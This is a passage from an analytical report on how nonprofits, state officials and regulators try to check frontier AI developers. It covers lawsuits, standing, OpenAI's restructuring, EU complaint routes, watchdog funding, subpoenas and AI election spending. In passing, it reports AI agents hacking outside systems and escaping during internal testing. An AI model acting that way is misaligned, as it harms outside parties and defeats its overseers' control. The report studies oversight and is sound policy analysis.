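These statements help to show that the companies knew of the danger, but they don't prove that any particular model is dangerous. A ruling that relied heavily on them could also give executives a good reason to stop making such warnings, and the public would then lose one of its few sources of candid information about the industry.

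Bot Mutiny found no ruling and no response from the companies on 13 November. A response was not due for some time, since a defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint.

### Can staff time count as lost money?

Civil society groups must first show that they have the right to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law. Until 2004 anyone could bring a case under this law on the public's behalf, and some lawyers abused this by threatening small businesses over trivial breaches and demanding settlements. Voters then passed Proposition 64, which limits private cases to people and organisations that have "lost money or property" because of the practice they are challenging.

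A professional body persuaded the state's supreme court to interpret that limit generously. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, objected to an Aetna policy that discouraged doctors in the insurer's network from referring patients to providers outside it. The association's staff spent more than 200 hours investigating the policy and advising doctors how to deal with it, and the association then sued Aetna under the UCL.

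In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the court held that an organisation has standing if it spends resources responding to a practice that threatens a genuine mission it already had. Spending on the lawsuit, or on preparing for it, doesn't count. Aetna had argued that the association had merely done its normal job and had lost nothing. The court disagreed because staff time costs money and the association could have used that time for something else. The court decided only that the association could sue, not whether Aetna's policy was unlawful.

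The November suit appears to depend on this rule. The four groups say they have had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harms that each company's models threaten (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They do not seem to claim that an AI agent hacked their own computers, which would be a more ordinary injury.

Some of the four non-profits fit the rule better than others. Public Citizen has campaigned for consumers since 1971, so it can plausibly say that AI has pulled its staff away from other work. The Alliance for Secure AI exists to campaign about AI, so the companies will ask what it would otherwise have been doing. The non-profits also have to connect their spending to particular practices at five companies, whereas the doctors' association was responding to one insurer's written policy. General worry about where the industry is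 heading may not be enough. But if one of the non-profits has standing against a company, the claim against that company can probably go ahead.

Their choice of a state court makes sense for the same reason. In a 2024 case about the abortion drug mifepristone, the US Supreme Court held unanimously that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by paying for research and advocacy against something it opposes. That decision binds federal courts, but California's courts can apply their own test for standing.

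### What the companies will probably argue

Apart from standing, the companies' most natural defence is that no law forbids most of what the groups want to stop. An "unlawful" practice under the UCL has to break some other law, and no statute bans superintelligence or recursive self-improvement. Hacking does break other laws, but the companies will say that they never intended it and that computer-crime laws generally require intent.

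The groups argue, in part, that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance, an old legal category for activities that endanger the health or property of a whole community. Californian courts have applied it to products. Ten of the state's cities and counties sued paint makers that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was poisonous, and in 2019 the paint makers settled for $305 million. But lead paint had already harmed many thousands of children. A judge may treat the hacking of a government database as a nuisance but refuse to apply the term to a catastrophe that has not happened.

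The companies can also cite SB 53. California's supreme court has held that judges may not use the UCL to forbid something the legislature has considered and decided to allow. The legislature considered catastrophic AI risk in 2025 and chose to require frameworks and reports rather than ban more capable models. The groups can reply that SB 53 leaves other laws in force, and that requiring companies to disclose a danger does not permit them to create it. This reply seems right for the hacking but less convincing for the general freeze.

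Google, Meta and SpaceX can also point out that the specific incidents in the complaint's opening pages involved OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. A judge would need evidence against each company before issuing an order against it.

The freeze would also be hard to word. If it barred a company from building a "more capable" model, the judge would have to be able to tell when the company had built one. Even METR, with its exceptional access to Anthropic, could not measure precisely how fast the company's models were improving. A new version might also be better at resisting hackers but worse at chemistry. The companies would dispute whether each release broke the order, and the judge would need a standing panel of experts to decide.

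In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) finds the nonprofits' evidence of control problems substantial but the case for the injunction they seek much harder to make. He argues that proving a technology is risky does not establish that a court may suspend it. Before the suit, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* found lawyers doubtful that anyone could sue to prevent an AI disaster.

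The groups could win a more limited court order that requires the two companies whose agents hacked outsiders to keep test systems off the internet until an expert has approved their security. This would address harm that has already occurred, and an inspector could check whether the companies complied. The groups might also gain a lot without any order, because they can demand internal documents and question executives under oath if the case survives the companies' first attempts to have it dismissed.

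A future suit could ask a court for much less than a freeze on the whole industry. California's courts sometimes let UCL claimants rely on statutes that private parties cannot enforce directly. A non-profit could therefore argue that a developer that breaks its own safety framework violates SB 53 and so commits an unlawful business practice. The non-profit would ask only for an order to follow the framework and leave penalties to the Attorney General. No court has ruled on this argument, and developers would say that the legislature deliberately chose a single enforcer.

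### Is this a job for a judge?

Many people who worry about AI would not want a single trial judge to decide how fast it develops. A judge hears one dispute and relies mostly on the evidence the parties choose to present. She cannot create an inspectorate or negotiate with China, and her order would bind five companies while their competitors could catch up. If she made a mistake, an appeal could take years.

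Courts have often accepted this kind of objection. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), several states asked federal judges to cap power companies' carbon emissions as a public nuisance. The US Supreme Court refused, partly because an expert agency was better equipped than a judge to set such limits. California's courts can also decline a UCL case that would require them to settle complex economic policy or do an agency's work.

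The plaintiffs answer that they want the court to apply ordinary law to an industry that has so far escaped it. In a passage Swenson quotes, they write that "no other industry is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable. They can also use the 2011 case to support their own. The judges in that case could leave the problem to the Environmental Protection Agency because Congress had already given it power over carbon emissions. No federal agency has a comparable mandate from Congress to limit frontier AI, and the Trump administration has encouraged companies to police themselves.

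That is a good reason for a court to hear the case, but it doesn't make a judge better at measuring a model's capabilities. The argument may also weaken with time. Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections and say they want to regulate AI. If Congress creates a regulator, a judge would have an easy reason to leave the matter to it.

### Officials who can sue

State attorneys general don't have these standing problems, because the law expressly lets them enforce many statutes on the public's behalf. They have become OpenAI's most active opponents in court. On 14 October 2026, eight of them, from Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, announced separate suits with the same lawyers and long identical passages. Many of the claims resemble those that states had just settled with Meta, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*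 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

Florida has asked for something closer to what the non-profits want. In June its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety. Three months later he asked the judge for a temporary order that would stop the company from building new models without independent guardrails and keep children off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The judge had not ruled by mid-November.

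Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI told Reuters it had paused training its most capable models after Florida asked for a court order, and would not resume until it had added safeguards. If so, Florida's request preceded a bigger concession than any rating or open letter has obtained. Florida's contribution is hard to judge because OpenAI was also dealing with escapes by its own agents. Since no court ordered the pause, OpenAI can decide for itself when the new safeguards are good enough.

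Florida's request is easier to defend than the non-profits'. It would let OpenAI continue under outside supervision, so the judge would not have to define what counts as a more capable model. He would still have to decide who counts as independent, which is difficult.

Groups can also sue officials, and standing is much easier to establish when they want documents. Under the federal Freedom of Information Act, anyone may ask an agency for records, and an unlawful refusal is itself the injury needed for standing. In September an ethics watchdog sued the Trump administration for information about its "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. Such a suit could reveal what the government asks of developers before a release, but probably not test results that companies gave it in confidence, because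 the act exempts confidential business information.

### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

Civil society's clearest success with officials so far came through charity law. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and from 2019 it ran its business through a subsidiary that the non-profit controlled. In 2024 it planned to free the business from that control to raise money more easily.

A charity must keep using its assets for its purpose, but members of the public generally have no standing to enforce this. State attorneys general do, so OpenAI's critics had to petition those of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters.

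Public Citizen wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, about OpenAI in 2024. A coalition of Californian charities, foundations and labour groups did the same in January 2025 and had more than 50 members by April. It asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI and protect its charitable assets from private investors. That April, a separate open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep OpenAI's non-profit in control. Its signers included former OpenAI employees, law professors and Nobel laureates. One of its organisers, Tyler Whitmer, now represents the non-profits in the San Francisco suit.

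On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control after all. It said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general's offices. In October both officials agreed not to oppose a revised restructuring, on several conditions:

- The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
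- The foundation's safety committee can require safeguards and can stop the release of a model.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to how it is governed.

The campaign probably made it harder for the two attorneys general, both elected, to approve OpenAI's original plan quietly, and it supplied them with legal arguments. OpenAI gave civic leaders some credit when it explained its reversal, which matched the main demand of the April letter less than two weeks after the letter was published. But companies have reasons to flatter their critics, the attorneys general had a legal duty to examine the plan, and Elon Musk was suing to stop it. There is much less reason to credit the campaign with the details of the October conditions, which came out of private negotiations.

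The campaigners also lost on important points. The Californian coalition had wanted an independent charity to hold the assets, but the foundation's board and the company's board have nearly the same members. The foundation received a stake of about 26% in the company, and investors' profits are no longer capped. The conditions also did not prevent the July 2026 escape, which happened during internal testing, where a power to stop releases is of limited use.

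The officials' leverage came from OpenAI's need to finish the deal. Its investors, led by SoftBank, could cut a $40 billion funding round to $20 billion if the restructuring was not complete by the end of 2025, so a long court fight with either state would have been very expensive even if OpenAI had won. Other developers may never face the same pressure. Google and Meta have no charitable parent, and Anthropic has always been a for-profit company, so a state's charity regulator has no similar leverage over them.

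### Complaints in Europe

Under the EU AI Act, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Article 89 gives a formal right to complain to that office only to "downstream providers", meaning companies that build their own AI systems on somebody else's model. Article 85 lets any person or organisation that suspects a breach complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products follow the rules, but these authorities don't supervise general-purpose models.

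If a watchdog group can't file a complaint itself, it could work with a small software firm that builds on the developer's model. The firm could file the complaint and attach the group's evidence. It would have to identify the rule and explain the suspected breach. The firm would mainly worry that the developer might cut off its access to the model.

The second route is the AI Office's scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. The panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU. The office can then examine the model. Outsiders cannot require an alert, but they can send evidence to the experts, who are better placed than most officials to judge it. This may be the act's most promising option for a group with good technical findings but no legal standing.

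Consumer organisations can also sue under the EU's directive on representative actions, which has applied since June 2023. Each country approves organisations to sue on consumers' behalf, and the AI Act is among the laws they can enforce. An approved organisation can get an order against an unlawful practice without proving that any consumer lost money or that the company meant to do wrong. The American rules on standing are far stricter.

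But the breach must harm, or be able to harm, consumers' collective interests. A chatbot that manipulates its users would clearly qualify. A missing risk assessment for biological weapons is less certain to qualify, because the danger is to everyone rather than to the developer's customers in particular. Most consumer groups also lack the expertise for such a case, and in many countries they would have to pay the company's legal costs if they lost.

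European privacy law has been used against frontier developers for longer than the AI Act. In June 2024 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, complained to regulators in 11 countries about Meta's plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts. About a week later, Meta paused the plan at the Irish regulator's request. Privacy regulators must handle such complaints and tell the complainant the outcome, which the AI Act does not require of the AI Office.

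The pause lasted until May 2025. By then Meta had made it easier for users to object, and the Irish regulator let it go ahead. A German consumer organisation asked a court in Cologne for an urgent order to stop the training, but the court refused four days before Meta began. The complaints had delayed the use of one kind of data by eleven months, and Meta could train on data from the rest of the world in the meantime.

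## Who pays the watchdogs, and what happens when companies push back?

Reading system cards, testing models and filing lawsuits all require paid staff. Most groups that do this work on frontier AI depend on donations, and the people most willing to give often made their money in technology or already hold strong views about AI.

### Where the money comes from

METR, the evaluator that worked inside Anthropic, has the strictest funding rule. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations that frontier developers' employees make or direct. It names many of its supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AI Security Institute, and earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. It promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it cannot remove.

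METR used to be more flexible about funding. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that it was open to gifts from developers' staff if the donors were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. She admitted that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

A ban on employees' gifts does not cover investors. Schmidt Sciences spends the money of Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who invested in Anthropic in 2021. METR also receives grants on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes the fortune of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led the same investment round. If the two men still hold their shares, bad news about Anthropic costs them money. METR still said publicly in November that Anthropic had understated how much AI was speeding up its research,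 so these ties have not obviously made METR reluctant to criticize the company.

Tallinn is also one of five directors of the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the AI Safety Index. According to the institute's *Finances*, it refuses money from governments, big technology companies and AI developers. Elon Musk paid for its first research grants soon after its founding in 2014. The institute now relies heavily on a 2021 gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In 2025 it spent $46.2 million, of which $26.7 million went to other charities and $5.8 million to media and outreach.

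Tallinn is a past donor to the institute and is subject to the same conflict-of-interest policy as its other directors. But he was also an early investor in Anthropic, which the institute's index ranks first. There is little sign of favouritism, since outside experts set the grades and the institute's chair signed the statement calling Anthropic unsafe. The index should still list each director's shareholdings beside the grades.

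AVERI, the non-profit that Miles Brundage runs to promote audits of frontier AI, had raised $7.5 million of a $13 million target when it launched in January 2026. AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, a summary of a Fortune article, lists the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company among AVERI's donors. That company sells the AIUC-1 certificate and would gain if audits became standard practice. Employees of AI companies also donated, and The Decoder quotes Brundage as saying they "know where the bodies are buried". AVERI accepts free use of developers' models but no money from the developers, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026).

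Public Citizen depends much less on technology fortunes. It raises money from its members and foundations, and refuses donations from companies and governments.

The Midas Project is tiny by comparison. American law requires charities like it to publish an annual return showing how much they raised, but lets them keep donors' names private. Some groups disclose much more. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more with its date and often its purpose, including $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder that also supports AVERI. A watchdog that accuses companies of leaving things out should publish a similar list.

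### What Anthropic's share sale changes

Coefficient Giving was founded by Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, another early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson said the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not personally profit from it (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). This removes their personal motive to protect the company, but the non-profit will still have more to give away if Anthropic's shares rise.

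Anthropic's staff could soon become an even larger source of money. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), about half of them take part in a share-donation scheme, and the company adds three shares for every one that a longer-serving employee gives. TechCrunch valued employees' pledges at about $23 billion and the company's matching gifts at $53 billion, based on a price of $95 a share. If a thousandth of the combined total went to groups that monitor AI developers, they would receive $76 million, about ten times what AVERI had raised at its launch.

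Little of it will arrive before spring 2027, because many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until then. Anthropic's seven founders have also pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but they may have to wait until November 2027. In its filing, the company calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

The matching scheme makes it harder to separate a company's money from its employees'. If a long-serving engineer gives a watchdog $100,000 in shares, Anthropic may add $300,000. A watchdog that accepts gifts from staff but not from companies would have to decide whether to take the $300,000.

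A group that keeps donated shares also acquires a stake in the company it monitors. It can remove that stake by selling them at once, but it will still depend on next year's donations, which will vary with the share price and with whether the donors are still pleased with its work. Some gifts will also be hard to trace, because many donors use donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that let them recommend grants without revealing their names to the recipient. METR's ban covers such gifts if an employee directs them, but METR would have to ask the fund whether an employee had done so.

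The ban will also become more expensive to keep. Barnes wrote that fundraising limits METR's hiring because AI companies pay so much, and a rival evaluator with looser rules could soon offer far better salaries.

### Losing access

METR still depends on developers for access to models and internal documents. In an early statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that developers had made no formal commitments to give it access.

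METR has since negotiated better terms for particular projects. For its first Frontier Risk Report, participating developers could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over its conclusions. To keep companies' trust, METR also sorts sensitive information into six levels of confidentiality, described in *How we protect confidential information* (2026). No developer would let METR in without such precautions, and METR has no legal right to insist on access.

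In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political advertisements with volunteers' help, saying their tool broke its privacy rules. AI developers can close accounts too. In September 2024 OpenAI warned some users that they could lose access to its o1 model after they had tried to make it reveal its hidden reasoning. One of them said this interfered with his safety research.

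The Midas Project works only from what companies publish, so it has no privileged access to lose and can accuse any company it likes.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

On 19 August 2025, a man brought a subpoena from OpenAI, a legal demand for documents, to Tyler Johnston's home. Johnston was the founder and only employee of the Midas Project (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*). OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, most of them over its restructuring.

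OpenAI wanted the Midas Project's communications with journalists, lawmakers and others about the company's restructuring. Nathan Calvin of Encode received his subpoena from a sheriff's deputy as he sat down to dinner. He says OpenAI asked for all his private communications about SB 53, which was then before California's legislature. *OpenAI #15*, by thezvi, quotes his account at length. The San Francisco Foundation received a subpoena after leading a petition to the state's attorney general against the restructuring.

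OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said it needed the documents for its legal fight with Elon Musk, who ran the competitor xAI. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk or other rivals had funded or coordinated with its critics. Kwon said that Encode had taken Musk's side in the case, that companies routinely use sheriffs to serve subpoenas, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but only suggested ways to fit it with other rules, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

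Part of this explanation is reasonable. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring, and a company may fairly ask whether its opponent in court is paying for a campaign against it. But OpenAI could have found that out by asking only about Musk's funding and contact with him. Calvin's messages about SB 53 had no clear link to the lawsuit. Johnston, an unlikely ally for Musk, pointed out that the Midas Project had said Musk ran xAI so badly that it made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison". Even Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the company's conduct.

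The subpoenas silenced neither group. SB 53 became law that September, and the Midas Project later accused OpenAI of breaking it. But in *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*, Johnston says insurers then refused to cover his organisation because of news reports about the subpoena. Without insurance, a small group has to consider whether it could survive a libel suit, even one it would win.

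The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* cites the subpoenas as one reason leaders of other charities are uneasy about the foundation that now controls OpenAI. The foundation could become one of the largest donors in the country, so a charity that hopes for a grant has another reason to keep quiet.

### The industry's election money

Some investors and executives have tried to influence the people who write AI laws. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, is a network built around a super PAC, an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws such as SB 53. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,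 and his wife gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

The total is hard to establish. NOTUS reported that Leading the Future said it and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) describes filings that showed $50.8 million. The larger figure includes non-profit groups, whose donors are harder to trace. The network also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept.

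A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and has Anthropic's backing. In 2026, Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a non-profit associated with the network, on condition that it did not spend the money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that by June, committees that favoured more regulation had spent nearly $28 million on the elections and their opponents had spent $22 million.

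| Race in 2026 | Network and candidate | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, against Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million | Bores lost |
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Public First, for Bores | About $15 million | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future and a pro-data-centre group, for Darline Graham | $4.8 million | Graham lost |
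| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future, for Aaron Flint | $590,000 | Flint lost |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future, for Jared Moskowitz | $260,000 | Moskowitz won |
| Florida 25th District | Public First, for Scott Singer | $857,000 | Singer lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, for Pete Ricketts | $274,000 | Ricketts won |

Leading the Future could count the defeat of Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, as a success. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and Bores said the spending had drawn attention to the issue. In South Carolina, the money became a liability when Graham's opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Molly White (2026) calculated in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that most of the money AI and cryptocurrency committees spent on competitive races went to losing candidates. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,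 had conceded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Election results may understate Leading the Future's effect. A legislator who saw $8 million spent to defeat Bores might hesitate to write her own AI bill, and nobody would know. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the elections (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). That is nearly three times what AVERI had raised at its launch.

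### Whom do the watchdogs speak for?

Companies' allies accuse the watchdogs of having hidden backers. Crozier (2026) reported in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of Anthropic support supposedly independent organisations that warn about AI. Stricter rules could benefit Anthropic if it can afford to comply more easily than its competitors. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) calls the AI safety field "a partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts" and criticises METR's chief executive for supporting open borders.

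An opinion about immigration has no bearing on whether METR counted Anthropic's survey answers correctly. The funding links deserve a more careful answer. The usual one is that anyone can check the watchdogs' claims. This works well for the Midas Project, because a reader can open the GPT-6 Astra system card and see that the risk tiers are missing, whoever pays Johnston's salary. It works less well for METR's redacted evidence or the Future of Life Institute's confidential individual grades.

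Checking what a group publishes also cannot reveal what it chose to ignore. A watchdog could publish nothing false and still investigate only the companies its donors dislike. One test is whether a group criticises companies its donors have invested in. The Center for AI Safety passes that test, since it received millions of dollars from Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, and later organised the statement against Anthropic.

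Buterin's quarrel with the Future of Life Institute is also evidence that donors don't control these groups. He says he expected the institute to raise at most $25 million from the cryptocurrency he gave it, but it sold the tokens for about $500 million. He now objects to its turn towards cultural and political campaigning and thinks some of the safeguards it favours are too fragile, according to BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*. The institute has continued anyway. His gift made it independent of companies, governments and Buterin himself, so very few people could stop it if it went wrong.

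Nobody elected these groups, and they disagree about what to worry about. The Future of Life Institute wants to prohibit superintelligence for now, while Public Citizen's campaigns include opposing data centres and corporate election spending. This matters little when a group publishes evidence for elected officials or regulators to act on. It matters more when a group asks a judge to freeze the whole industry, because a judge who agreed would impose that group's priorities on everyone else.

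### Protecting critics and researchers

Most American states have laws against "strategic lawsuits against public participation", or SLAPPs, which are meant to silence critics by making them pay for a defence. Under California's law, someone sued for speaking on a public issue can ask for an early ruling. A claimant who then fails to show a reasonable chance of winning must pay the defendant's legal costs.

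Two lawsuits that Musk's company X filed against its critics in 2023 show the value of these laws. In March 2024, a federal judge in San Francisco used California's law to throw out most of X's case against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, writing that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. X sued Media Matters in Texas, where federal courts do not apply the state's equivalent law. That case dragged on, and Media Matters laid off staff.

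Anti-SLAPP laws would not have helped Johnston or Calvin much, because OpenAI demanded their documents without suing them. Federal rules require lawyers to avoid unduly burdening people who receive subpoenas, and judges can order lawyers to pay if they don't. The First Amendment also partly protects a campaign's private communications. But the recipient usually needs a lawyer to invoke either protection. A better rule would make a company explain to a judge why it needs a critic's documents before it sends the subpoena, and pay the critic's costs if the request is too broad.

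Outside testers need protection from being sued or having their accounts closed. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for AI research, under which developers would promise not to do either to researchers who test models in good faith. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support. The Justice Department already tells prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the federal hacking law, but companies can still sue or ban them. It is also unclear whether the policy covers someone who tests a chatbot for dangerous medical advice.

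A person who wants help with a weapon could claim to be a researcher to gain the protection of a safe harbour. Registering testers in advance and requiring them to report dangerous results privately would reduce this risk. The law should also let someone other than the developer decide who is acting in good faith, since a company could otherwise exclude the researchers who embarrass it most.

Even a generous safe harbour would cover only models that outsiders can already use. Europe's Digital Services Act offers a partial precedent for access to internal models and test records. It lets regulator-approved researchers demand certain data from the largest online platforms. If frontier developers had to provide similar access, METR could publish an unwelcome finding without worrying that the company would deny it access in future.
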